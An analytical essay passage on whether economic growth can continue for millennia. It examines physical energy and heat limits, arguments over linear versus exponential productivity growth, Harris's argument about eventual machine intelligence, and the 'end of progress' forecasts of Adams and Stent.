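Growth of a few per cent a year seems normal because it began before anyone now alive was born, but it must be recent. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If it had grown at 2 per cent a year for the past thousand years, it would have started at about $250,000, or a tenth of a cent per person. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, by the economist Wim Naudé (2026), cites estimates from Our World in Data that output rose about 3.5-fold between AD 1 and 1700 and about 200-fold after that.

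Karnofsky sees three main ways for the present pattern to end. In stagnation, growth slows until the economy reaches its maximum size, after which people can only argue about how to divide it. In an explosion, growth speeds up until output doubles every year or faster, perhaps because people learn to copy minds or build sufficiently advanced AI. Yearly doubling would reach the atom limit within 250 years, and monthly doubling within 20. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic either kills everyone or damages civilisation so badly that it never regains today's rate of growth.

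Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of the three, because growth has accelerated over history as a whole and Roodman's model projects that acceleration to infinity this century. This is the weakest part of Karnofsky's case, since growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. He acknowledges that people dispute whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* points out that economists' long-range projections generally show growth rates continuing to fall. But those projections cover decades, so they are little guide to the next several thousand years.

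If growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries, the present century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever. For a species that survived a million years, 82 centuries would be less than 1 per cent of its history. This weakens Bostrom's argument that it would be quite a coincidence if humanity's final condition began just now. If fast growth can only be brief, everyone who lives through it lives at an unusual time, and some must live near its end.

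### Energy, heat and the price of essentials

In *Limits to economic growth*, a commentary in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) describes limits that growth would reach much sooner than the one set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. World energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. Murphy assumes a rate of 2.3 per cent, which multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. Starting from today's 18 terawatts (trillion watts), energy use would in about 400 years exceed all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, in 1,300 years the entire output of the Sun, and in 2,400 years that of all the stars in the Milky Way combined. The last is impossible, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

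Heat sets a limit of its own. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth has to warm until it gives off as much as it takes in. With Murphy's figures, the balance for each square metre of sunlight that the Earth intercepts is

961 + 0.1 × 10^(t/100) = 4σ(T − 33)^4

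Here 961 is the absorbed sunlight in watts, 0.1 is the waste heat in the year 2000, t is the number of years since then and σ is a physical constant. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, including 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect. The warming from waste heat would stay below 1°C until 2200 and reach about 6°C by 2300. The average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water around 2430.

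Murphy uses the calculation to show that energy growth on Earth must stop within a few centuries, not to predict that any of this will happen. He thinks growth could stop within decades because fossil fuels made most of it possible. The heat limit applies mainly to sources such as nuclear power. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so the supply of sunlight limits them first. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth (2020)* applies the same two constraints, supply and heat, to an economy that protects its environment, and also concludes that such an economy cannot grow indefinitely.

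It is harder to show that a limit on energy also limits the economy. Output has grown about 1 percentage point a year faster than energy use, partly because machines have become more efficient and partly because people spend more on things like counselling and art. Murphy doubts that efficiency can contribute much more in the long run. White LEDs, for example, are already within a factor of three of their theoretical maximum efficiency. If so, continued growth would have to come from activities that need hardly any physical resources.

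To test this, Murphy supposes that physical resources account for half the economy when their use stops growing. If the economy still grows tenfold per century, their share falls to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd because everyone needs these things and nobody can produce more of them, so one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical resources must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that economic growth ends when their share falls to that level. If the minimum were 25 per cent, the economy could at most double after physical growth stopped.

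### Can value grow without more matter and energy?

Murphy had made the same argument earlier in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, an account of a dinner conversation on Do the Math, and many economists have answered it. In a 2012 rebuttal reposted on Noahpinion, Noah Smith accepts that energy use cannot grow forever but denies that this settles anything about economic growth. He points out that air is finite and everyone needs it, yet it costs nothing. If someone tried to buy up all the air, its price would rise until they had to stop. The example shows that an essential good can be cheap, but it is less convincing for energy in Murphy's scenario. There is far more air than people want to use, whereas Murphy assumes that demand for energy has already reached the limit of supply.

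Hanson's objection, in Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits*, is more damaging. He uses a standard formula for how the benefit people get, U, depends on energy, E, and on everything else, N:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

In a competitive market, people then spend a fixed share a of their income on energy, however large N becomes. If that share is 10 per cent and the supply of energy never changes, a thousandfold increase in N still raises U about 500-fold. The price of energy rises along with incomes, but growth continues, so a minimum share for physical resources is not enough to stop it.

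But Hanson's formula assumes that more of other things can always make up for a lack of energy. Another common formula makes the two harder to substitute:

U = 1 / (0.1/E + 0.9/N)

If E and N both start at 1, U also starts at 1. With E fixed, U can never rise above 10, even if N becomes infinite, and people eventually spend nearly all their income on energy. The dispute therefore depends on how far people can replace physical goods with other things. Murphy has to show that this becomes hard enough to stop growth, while his opponents have to show that people can increase the value they get from a fixed amount of matter and energy by a constant percentage each year for thousands of years.

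Neither side has shown whether economic growth can be separated from ecological impact. Vaclav Smil claims that the idea of separating them "contradicts physical laws", according to a review in The New Atlantis. Physical laws limit how much energy and material people can use, but they do not determine the value of a song or a mathematical proof.

Jason Crawford's *Can growth continue?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022) argues that ideas drive growth and that the number of possible ideas is vast. He gives DNA sequences as an example. A strand of only 116 bases has more possible sequences than the galaxy has atoms, so the number of atoms does not limit the number of designs. However, most random DNA sequences are useless, and a vast number of possible designs doesn't mean that the best ones will keep improving by 2 per cent a year.

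Karnofsky took up the same objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021). He grants that an economy of the required size is conceivable, because people might discover an experience that they value at 10^85 dollars. To show the scale, he imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth a whole year of today's world output. He then imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds, and one of these perfect years for every atom in the galaxy. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 because he uses ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, the year for each atom would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much as a perfect year.

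He treats this as a reason for doubt and says he never meant to prove sustained growth impossible. In his view, the only evidence that 2 per cent growth will last 10,000 years is a trend just two centuries or so old.

Hanson agrees with Murphy's conclusion for a similar reason. He expects strongly diminishing returns to better designs. If the value of virtual worlds grew by 4 per cent a year, it would increase a billionfold in 529 years. Someone should then be willing to give up half the value of their present virtual world for a one in two billion chance of living in one from 529 years later. Hanson thinks people are nowhere near willing to take that gamble.

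These comparisons assume that economic growth measures how much better life gets. Tyler Cowen questions such long extrapolations in Marginal Revolution's *Dialogue between an economist and a physicist* (2024). He thinks that growth could continue without using ever more energy, but that after centuries the figures would describe "very different things" from today's economy. Statisticians can compare this year's output with last year's because most of the goods are the same, but two economies 8,000 years apart might have almost no goods in common. On this view, growth by a factor of 10^70 might not mean that anyone's life is unimaginably good, and the figure would have little other meaning.

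Physics may also limit value itself. A reader's review of *This Can't Go On* notes that even simulated people need information, and that the physics of black holes restricts how much information fits into a region of space. The limit that Sandberg cites is about 10^43 bits for one kilogram and one metre. It rises in proportion to mass and to size, reaching roughly 10^107 bits for the whole galaxy. If value were proportional to information, and today's economy amounted to a single bit, growth of 2 per cent a year would reach the limit in about 12,400 years. Growth could continue indefinitely only if the value of each bit could also increase without end.

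The reply that value can grow without more matter does little to help the end-state view. Karnofsky thinks that an economy of this size would require "fundamentally re-engineering something about the human experience". If he is right, growth can continue for 10,000 years only by transforming the human condition. Smith also expects growth to end, but because people will use technology to change their own desires until they are satisfied with what they have. Output would then stagnate, but psychological suffering might become rare, which is one of the conditions Bostrom lists as posthuman.

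### Naudé's estimates of how long industrial civilisation has left

Several writers have tried to work out when growth or industrial civilisation will end. Naudé's paper (IZA Discussion Paper No. 18447, March 2026) gives a range of estimates, which were reached by different methods and do not all refer to the same event.

| Time left | What ends | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13,000 years (95 per cent range) | Industrial civilisation | Gott's rule, with a start in 1700 |
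| About 900 years (even chance) | Humanity | Doomsday argument, with 117 billion births so far and 134 million a year from now on |
| About 3,500 years (even chance) | Humanity | The same, but population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there |
| About 400 years | Growth on Earth | Energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year and the waste heat boils the oceans |
| About 26 years after the invention of superintelligence | Growth on Earth | Output grows by 35 per cent a year and energy use keeps pace |

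The first three estimates inherit the problems of Gott's rule and the doomsday argument. They are also sensitive to their inputs. For example, using Bostrom's figure of 60 billion past births reduces the 900 years to about 450. Naudé also takes the midpoint of the first range, about 6,500 years, as the average lifetime of a technological civilisation, but Gott's rule doesn't give an average.

The fourth estimate is Murphy's calculation with slightly different figures. Naudé estimates that the economy has grown by 1.84 per cent a year since 1750. If energy use grew at that rate, the oceans would boil in about 510 years, although his conclusion gives 400 years for growth of 1.8 per cent.

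The last estimate contains a slip. Naudé assumes that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast as output, or 31.5 per cent a year, but then divides by 35 per cent. His assumptions actually give about 30 years, a figure he also states elsewhere in the paper. More importantly, nobody would continue to expand energy use on Earth until the oceans boiled. The calculation shows that growth this rapid would have to slow down, move into space or stop using more energy within a few decades, not that civilisation would end.

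Naudé also offers a theory of why the end should come early. He treats the Industrial Revolution as the result of at least six "hard steps", improbable developments that all had to happen first. He compares the growth that followed to a cancer that eventually kills its host. He chose six from a list of causes such as a large population, good institutions and cheap energy. When he tried to estimate the number from accepted figures for world output before 1700, he got 0.6. He then recalculated those figures to fit six, so the new figures cannot be evidence for the theory.

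A more useful point comes from a textbook by Murphy, which Naudé quotes. Murphy argues that if growth in energy use has only a few hundred years left and has already lasted longer than that, humanity is nearer the end of its growth phase than the beginning. Transhumanists, by contrast, take rapid growth as a sign that humanity is at an early stage. Both could be right, because humanity could continue to develop in other ways long after its energy use stops growing.

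### What has to change if growth slows

Karnofsky makes a strong case that growth at today's percentage rate is temporary, but the end-state view doesn't require the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year forever. Its defenders could say that growth will slow to zero while people go on living much as they do now, which is a version of Karnofsky's stagnation scenario. Murphy expects the end of growth to force radical changes in finance and politics, but people in such a society might still have the same lifespans and the same kinds of minds as people today.

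Karnofsky needs a further premise about how much happens before growth stops to support the developmental view. If output grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be about seven times as large as now after one century and about 2,800 times as large after four. The physical limits set the latest possible date for the end of growth, but growth could stop long before then for social or economic reasons. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture would supply the premise, as would good evidence that machines can take over research.

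Growth could also slow without stopping. The table shows what different kinds of growth would produce over Karnofsky's 8,200 years.

| Growth from now on | Output after 8,200 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 3 × 10^70 |
| 1 per cent a year | 3 × 10^35 |
| 0.2 per cent a year | 13 million |
| 2 per cent of today's output added each year | 165 |

A lower growth rate only delays the problem. At 1 per cent a year, the galaxy would have to hold more economies of today's size than it has atoms after about 16,000 years, and at 0.2 per cent after about 80,000. Linear growth avoids the problem for all practical purposes. Adding 2 per cent of today's output each year for 8,200 years gives 1 + 0.02 × 8,200 = 165 times today's output, or one economy of today's size for every 3 × 10^67 atoms in the galaxy.

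Linear growth also removes most of Murphy's difficulty. If energy use rose 165-fold with no gain in efficiency, it would reach about 3,000 terawatts, or 2.4 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By his formula, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 1.5°C over more than eight thousand years.

An economy that grows like this can therefore keep growing far into the future, and some economists think productivity has grown in roughly this way. By the end, its growth rate would have fallen to about 0.01 per cent a year, which would look like stagnation in percentage terms. But if population stayed at its present level, average income would be about $2 million a year in today's money. That alone would not transform the human condition, since people with such incomes today still age and die.

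## Linear progress and the claim that any progress is enough

An economy whose output rises by the same amount each year could grow for thousands of years before it met a physical limit, though it is less clear that such slow growth would ever transform the human condition. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the American writer Sam Harris (2016) argued that the speed of progress makes no difference to whether people eventually build machines with general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains. He said that "any progress is enough" (as worded in the subtitles hosted by Amara) and that he expects people to succeed eventually "unless we are interrupted".

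His argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the product of physical processes. Brains consist of atoms and have general intelligence, so other arrangements of atoms could have it too.
2. People will go on improving the intelligence of their machines.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest level possible.

Harris concludes that if all three premises are true, machines will at some point become more intelligent than people. None of the premises specifies a rate of progress, and he adds that neither Moore's law nor exponential progress has to continue for this to happen.

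The first premise gives the argument an advantage over most forecasts of transformation, because human-level intelligence already exists in billions of brains and so must be physically possible. By contrast, nobody can be sure that a person could live for 500 years, because nobody ever has. Harris supports the third premise by pointing out that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. At that speed, a machine that reasoned no better than its designers would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week.

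The second premise is harder to assess because it could mean only that machines will get better each year, or that the improvements will add up to human intelligence and beyond. Harris needs the stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker one. It would follow if progress kept up at least a steady pace, and there is some evidence that technology as a whole has done so.

### Does productivity rise in a straight line?

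Economists often measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a factory makes more than it did last year with the same hours of work and the same machines, its TFP has risen. In the standard formula, a country's output is

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third.

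Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, most growth theory has assumed that total factor productivity (A) rises by a roughly constant percentage each year. In *Additive Growth* (2022, revised 2023), Philippon argued that it rises by a roughly constant amount, so that growth is linear, or "additive" in his term. If growth were exponential, the yearly gains would get larger over time, and Philippon looked for this in data on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019.

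Philippon begins with two imaginary forecasters in 1983. One fits an exponential curve to US total factor productivity (TFP) since 1947, and the other fits a straight line. Both fit those years about equally well, but when extended to 2019, the straight line stays close to actual TFP and the exponential ends up far too high. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year throughout. That was growth of 2.5 per cent at first, but only 1.25 per cent forty years later, when TFP had doubled. On Philippon's account, the yearly gains never shrank, so the slowdown in American productivity that has long puzzled economists did not happen.

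A single forecast could succeed by luck, so Philippon repeated the exercise for every year, estimating the recent trend from past data and projecting it forward. For the postwar United States, the additive model's forecasts were typically off by 4.7 per cent of average TFP at ten years and 6.9 per cent at twenty. The exponential model's were off by 6.4 and 11.2 per cent. He then simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential, with the same average and volatility as in the American data. The additive model's forecasts were more accurate by as large a margin as in the real data in only about 2 per cent of all the simulations, and in 4 per cent of those in which growth slowed.

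That last figure probably overstates the case. It counts every simulated history in which the second half was even slightly slower than the first, whereas American growth roughly halved. An exponential whose growth rate dropped for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a one-off boom, would also look much like a straight line over seventy years.

Across Philippon's 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the linear model's. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, fast enough for the two models to give very different forecasts, and its growth was linear. But countries that are catching up can copy technology from the leaders, and their growth tends to slow as they run out of things to copy. The United States, which was arguably at the technological frontier the whole time, is a better guide to how fast new technology appears.

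Philippon's explanation is that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it. A better microscope may lead to new drugs and better health, but the chain usually ends there. For growth to be exponential, the drugs would have to help people make still better microscopes, and so on. Additive growth means that φ is about 0 in the general equation X′ = gX^φ, whereas Kremer estimated 0.4. Philippon considered computer chips a partial exception, and thought it almost impossible to find an exception in services "short of a true AI revolution".

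### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe TFP over the last four centuries. If US TFP had always risen by its postwar yearly amount, it would have been zero in about 1907. To go back further, Philippon estimated TFP from British output per head until 1930 and used American TFP after that. He found long periods of linear growth separated by sudden increases in the yearly gain.

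| Period | Yearly gain (TFP in 1930 = 100) | Growth rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35 per cent |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9 per cent |
| Since 1930 | 4.2 | 4.2 per cent |

Philippon attributes the breaks to general-purpose technologies, which change many industries at once. The one around 1930 came when factories and households adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention. The break of 1650 fits less well, since it precedes the Industrial Revolution by a century. He suggests that people may simply have been working longer hours, but his British figures do not distinguish the effect of longer hours from that of better technology.

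The break in 1930 is real, but the ninefold jump overstates it because the series switches from Britain to the United States in that year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, used American data alone and found that the yearly gain rose about 3.5-fold between the 1920s and 1950. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones whose equation Kremer adapted.)

The breaks also change what the theory implies about the distant future. Philippon sketches a model in which, each year, a new general-purpose technology arrives with probability p and resets the yearly gain to some percentage of the current level of TFP. Growth is linear if p is 0 and exponential if p is 1. He thinks the historical record points to a p of 1 per cent or less. If p is 1 per cent and future breaks are on average as large as the last three, TFP averaged over all possible futures eventually grows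 by about 1 per cent a year, which is exponential. Three breaks are far too few to estimate such a figure with confidence. But linear growth within each era is compatible with much faster growth across eras, and the theory does not predict when the next break will come.

### Smaller percentages, larger gains

If no further break occurs, Philippon predicts that growth rates will fall towards zero while living standards rise by ever larger amounts. This sounds contradictory, but it follows from the way capital responds to technology. When TFP rises, people produce more and save part of it, so each worker gets more machines and buildings to work with. In the long run, capital settles at a constant multiple of output, K = cY. Putting this into the standard formula and solving for output per worker, y, gives

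y = c^(α/(1−α)) × A^(1/(1−α))

With a capital share of one third, the exponent on A is 1.5, so doubling TFP raises output per worker by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The table applies this exponent to TFP that starts at 1 and gains 0.025 a year.

| Year | TFP | Output per worker | Gain over the previous 40 years | Yearly growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – | 3.8 per cent |
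| 40 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 per cent |
| 80 | 3 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 per cent |
| 120 | 4 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 per cent |
| 160 | 5 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 per cent |

Each generation gains more than the one before, although the last column alone would suggest that the economy was in decline. Philippon forecast that US output in 2060 would be 59 per cent higher than in 2020 if population stayed constant. An exponential forecast from the same data has output doubling over the same period, with an error range nearly three times as wide.

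The prediction that living standards will rise by ever larger amounts is less secure than the linear growth of TFP. It holds only if TFP includes the effects of better education. In the 2022 version, Philippon warns that the twentieth century's expansion of schooling may be impossible to repeat. He also cites research that attributes 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity over sixty years to the better use of talent as women and Black men entered professions that had largely excluded them, a change that can happen only once. If such sources of growth run out, living standards might rise by the same amount each year instead of a growing one, or the yearly gain in TFP might itself shrink.

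### Objections about volatility and the choice of period

How well a model fits depends partly on what it assumes about random fluctuations. *Report likelihood ratios*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calculated that the data on US TFP since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under additive growth as under the other model. That is enough to take someone from even odds to 98 per cent confidence in additive growth.

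Most of that advantage came from the fluctuations. The simple exponential model assumes that TFP always fluctuates by about the same percentage. In the additive model, the fluctuations keep the same absolute size, so they shrink in percentage terms as TFP grows, as they did in the data. When volatility was allowed to decline in both models in the critique, the ratio fell to 1.56 to 1, which raises a 50 per cent probability only to 61 per cent. Lukas Finnveden concluded in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* (2022) that the result should not shift anyone's opinion of exponential growth very far.

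Philippon had cited the same decline in volatility as evidence for his additive model, which explains it without any extra assumption. This supports the model as a whole, but growth could also have become steadier because of better economic policy or the shift towards services, and neither bears on whether the trend is linear. The objection applies less to his comparison of forecast errors, which measures only how far each forecast missed.

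The critique also questioned the long British series. Philippon's description has 11 adjustable parameters, because it uses three breaks and a separate trend and volatility for each stretch, while a plain exponential has two. When both models had the same number of breaks, starting from Philippon's dates, the data favoured exponential growth by 3,742 to 1. The critique warned against taking this number literally, since a mistake in the code or a fitting procedure that missed the best solution is more likely than a ratio that large. Even so, the comparison suggests that four centuries of data do not favour straight lines.

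Jones and colleagues answered part of this in 2026 with American data up to 2022. They started with a 90 per cent probability on the exponential model and updated it according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. Because noisy data can easily give one model a lead of 3 points on their scoring scale, they let such a lead multiply the odds by only about 2, instead of the usual 20. The additive model's probability stayed near its initial 10 per cent until the 1970s and then rose almost to 100. It also ended near 100 per cent when both models could have breaks in their trends, when the exponential model had one more break than the additive one, and when volatility could change between periods.

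This answers the objection about volatility, at least for the United States. The new tests did not include the long British series, so the objection about earlier centuries stands. Jones and colleagues also found that the additive model forecast better in all but one of the 23 countries (Ireland according to their text, Greece according to their table), and that the evidence for China was ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980. In a later version of the paper, they describe American growth as "conditionally additive".

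They concede that they cannot rule out a curve that bends upwards less sharply than an exponential, which any φ between 0 and 1 produces. With φ at one third, for example, TFP eventually rises in proportion to t^1.5. A straight line or a slightly upward-bending curve is therefore the best available description of TFP in the leading economy since about 1930. This pattern does not show that each new idea is as easy to find as the last, since the number of researchers has grown enormously over the same period.

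### When improvements never add up

Harris's argument doesn't require TFP to follow any particular curve, but it does require the improvements to accumulate. Something can improve at every step forever and still never reach a given level. The table compares three sequences of gains.

| Gain at each step | Total after 11 steps | Total after 12,367 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 11 | 12,367 | none |
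| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 3.02 | just over 10 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1.999 | just under 2 | 2 |

Constant gains of 1 reach a target of 3 in three steps, and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on pass it at the eleventh. Gains that start at 1 and halve each time never reach it, although every gain is positive. The claim that any progress is enough is therefore false if taken literally. Progress is enough if the gains add up to more than the remaining distance.

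Constant gains always do, whatever the distance. So do many kinds of shrinking gains. In the equation X′ = gX^φ, a negative φ means that improvements get smaller as the level rises. If φ is −1, each doubling of the level halves the yearly gain. Starting from a level of 1 with a gain of 1 a year, the solution is

X = √(1 + 2t)

which reaches 10 after about 50 years and 100 after about 5,000. Linear growth would get there in 9 and 99 years. Progress that slows in this way takes much longer, but it has no ceiling.

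Progress has a ceiling if the gains shrink by a fixed percentage each year. If a gain of 1 a year shrinks by 2 per cent annually, the total can never exceed 50. It reaches 40 after about 80 years but never reaches 60. The logistic curve behaves similarly as it approaches its upper level, as does any quantity with a natural maximum, such as the efficiency of a motor.

This pattern may also occur outside textbooks. The yearly gain in US TFP held steady, but in Philippon's figures the euro area's fell from 3.7 per cent of the 1947 American level before 1991 to 1.6 per cent afterwards. If it kept falling at that pace, the euro area's total gain after 2005 would never exceed 70 per cent of the 1947 American level, an amount the United States adds in about 26 years. Two averages are no basis for a forecast, and Europe can borrow American technology. But the example shows that steady gains can't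 be assumed, even in a rich economy that continues to innovate.

As with the logistic curve, early data are a poor guide to whether there is a limit. The second and third rows of the table start with the same two gains, and their third gains differ by only a twelfth.

Harris's first premise helps the argument as far as human-level intelligence. Since brains have reached that level, no law of physics can prevent all machines from reaching it. A particular method could still have a lower limit, and engineers would then need to find another, as Kurzweil expects them to. No example exists of intelligence well above the human level, so the argument for it rests on the third premise.

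The improvements also have to lead towards the target. Pocket calculators became faster and cheaper for decades without coming any closer to holding a conversation, because conversation requires abilities other than arithmetic. Harris describes machines that show "more and more intelligent behavior", which assumes that different abilities are stages in a single progression. A steady rise in TFP is even weaker evidence, since productivity, like output, can rise without any transformation.

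Finally, the claim that any progress is enough assumes that every necessary step is possible. The brain shows that evolution could produce general intelligence, but not that engineers can do so through a series of steps they are able to take. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, if true, would supply this missing premise, but it has not been proven.

### The odds of lasting long enough

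Harris's proviso, "unless we are interrupted", means that speed matters, because slower progress leaves more time for an interruption. If the risk that progress ends for good is a constant r each year, the chance that it lasts n years is (1 − r)^n. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, that chance is about 90 per cent for a century and 37 per cent for a thousand years.

Philippon's estimates let us compare a linear path with an exponential one. He estimates that US TFP was about 3 in 2020, relative to 1 in 1947, that it gains 0.027 a year, and that it grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a year over the forty years before 2020. The table shows how long each path takes to multiply TFP by a given factor, and the chance of lasting that long at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

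| TFP relative to 2020 | Linear: years needed | Chance of lasting | Exponential: years needed | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 110 | 89 per cent | 58 | 94 per cent |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 37 per cent | 193 | 82 per cent |
| 100 times | 11,000 | 0.002 per cent | 386 | 68 per cent |

The shape of growth largely determines the chance of reaching a distant target but hardly affects the chance of reaching a near one. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time needed and so squares the chance of success, which lowers it from about 90 to 82 per cent for a near target, but from about 37 to 14 per cent for a distant one.

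A risk of 0.1 per cent a year is an illustration, but not an extreme one. Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent chance that humanity fails to survive five centuries works out at about 0.07 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 49 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. At Bostrom's minimum of 25 per cent per century, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Nobody knows whether such risks would persist for a millennium.

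A long ascent becomes much safer if the risk of interruption declines. Suppose that the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, as it might if people spread to other planets or learned to prevent wars. The yearly risks then add up to only about 10 per cent over all future time, which leaves about a 90 per cent chance of never being interrupted. But if the risk shrinks too slowly, its total grows without limit, as the sum of the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on does, and an interruption eventually becomes almost certain.

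Whether the rate of progress matters also depends on whether the danger comes with time or with progress itself. An asteroid is as likely to strike in a century of slow progress as in one of fast progress, so faster progress leaves less time for a strike. But Bostrom expects the gravest threats to come from new technologies. If each of 100 necessary inventions carries a 1 per cent risk of ending the effort, the chance of completing them all is 37 per cent at any speed. Going slowly might even help by leaving more time to make each invention safe. If the risk per invention is the same at any speed, Harris is right that the rate doesn't affect whether people get there. His talk is mainly a warning that they might get there unprepared.

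Temporary interruptions matter less. If a civilisation collapses but its successors keep its books, they can continue from where it stopped. Even if they have to start again from nothing, a 37 per cent chance of success per attempt makes success likely over several attempts. Only extinction or a permanent end to research would rule it out.

Linear progress best supports the most modest claim in the developmental view, that the present condition is not final. If TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year as it has since the 1930s, people in 2100 will be considerably richer than people today, even though growth rates will have fallen the whole time. The claim that the present is far from final needs more support. Steady gains eventually cover any finite distance, but the claim also requires evidence that they lead toward the transformation and that people will survive and keep working until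 they reach it. Harris can offer such evidence for human-level machine intelligence, because brains exist, but there is no equivalent for most of the conditions on Bostrom's list.

Linear progress does not support the claim that transformation will come soon. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly, over many decades or even centuries, can accept all of Harris's premises. Calculating when transformation will come from a linear trend requires knowing the remaining distance and the yearly gain, and TFP measures neither for intelligence.

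## Adams, Stent and the rising cost of new ideas

Steady gains can eventually add up to any amount of progress, but only if people keep finding new ideas. Some writers take rapid progress as a sign that people will soon run out of them. On this view, the faster people make discoveries, the sooner they will have made all the important ones.

The American historian Henry Adams even calculated a date in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), which treated human thought as a substance that changes phase, as ice melts into water and water into steam. In his Religious Phase, which lasted until about 1600, people explained the world by hidden powers. Galileo, Bacon and Descartes then opened a Mechanical Phase, which lasted until about 1900, when electromagnetism and radium upset the older physics. An Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase would follow.

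Adams believed that the power at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold during the nineteenth century. That is a doubling every ten years, the rate that Kurzweil later assumed for the twenty-first. Even a comet falling into the Sun accelerates more slowly, so Adams gave up on gravity as a model and borrowed a law of squares from electricity. Each phase would move at the square of the speed of the one before it and last only the square root as long. From a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, he got

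Electric Phase: √300 ≈ 17.5 years, ending in 1917

Ethereal Phase: √17.5 ≈ 4 years, ending in 1921

Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would take 20 years and about 4.5 years, moving the limit to about 2025.

These dates depend on Adams's choice to count in years. Counted in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, the next phase lasts 60 and the last about 8, which puts the limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. Counted in decades, the limit falls in 1978. The square root of any number above 1 is also above 1, so under Adams's rule, phases counted in years would shrink towards one year each and continue forever. Progress stops in 1921 only because his list of phases ends there, when people have nothing left to study but thought itself.

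Adams offered the figures as an experiment and left the real formula to physicists. He didn't claim to know what would follow the limit. Thought might settle into an "indefinitely long stationary period", or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as a worm's change into a butterfly. Even someone who accepted his dates could therefore hold either the end-state view or the developmental one.

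### Stent's two reasons for an end

Adams gave a formula but no cause. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed causes in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. Dickerson and Delbruck set out his argument in a pair of reviews that share the book's main title. Stent argued that progress had been accelerating for millennia, but that people noticed it only about two hundred years ago, when they could see change within a lifetime. Since progress must have some upper limit, he reasoned, humanity would reach it within decades.

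Stent gave different reasons for different sciences. He thought chemistry and biology had few deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and their purpose less clear. Mathematics had no end either, but its future problems might be too hard for the brains humans had evolved. He also expected further research to become less and less useful once science had conquered hunger, cold and disease.

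Dickerson complained that Stent gave opposite reasons for the same conclusion, saying that chemistry and biology were at a dead end because their subject matter is finite, and physics because its subject matter is infinite. This is a little unfair, since a search can stop either because nothing is left to find or because what is left costs too much. But the difference matters for the future, because a richer society with better instruments could resume a search that had become too expensive.

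Stent's view is easiest to test in his own field, molecular genetics. By Dickerson's account, he thought it had become "both respectable and dull". Within fifteen years, biologists had learned to splice genes, read DNA sequences and copy DNA in a test tube, and since 2012 they have edited genomes with CRISPR. The ability to edit genes bears more directly on the human condition than the basic theory of the gene did. That holds even if, as Stent could have replied, none of these advances changed the theory.

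Stent's other reason was psychological. He thought that insecurity gives people a drive to master their surroundings, and that parents who grow up in comfort pass less of this drive to their children. He concluded that progress, by making life more comfortable, weakens the drive that produces it. He saw the beats and hippies as early signs of this, and expected a leisured society, rather like Polynesia as he pictured it, in which a few ambitious people would keep the economy running for everyone else.

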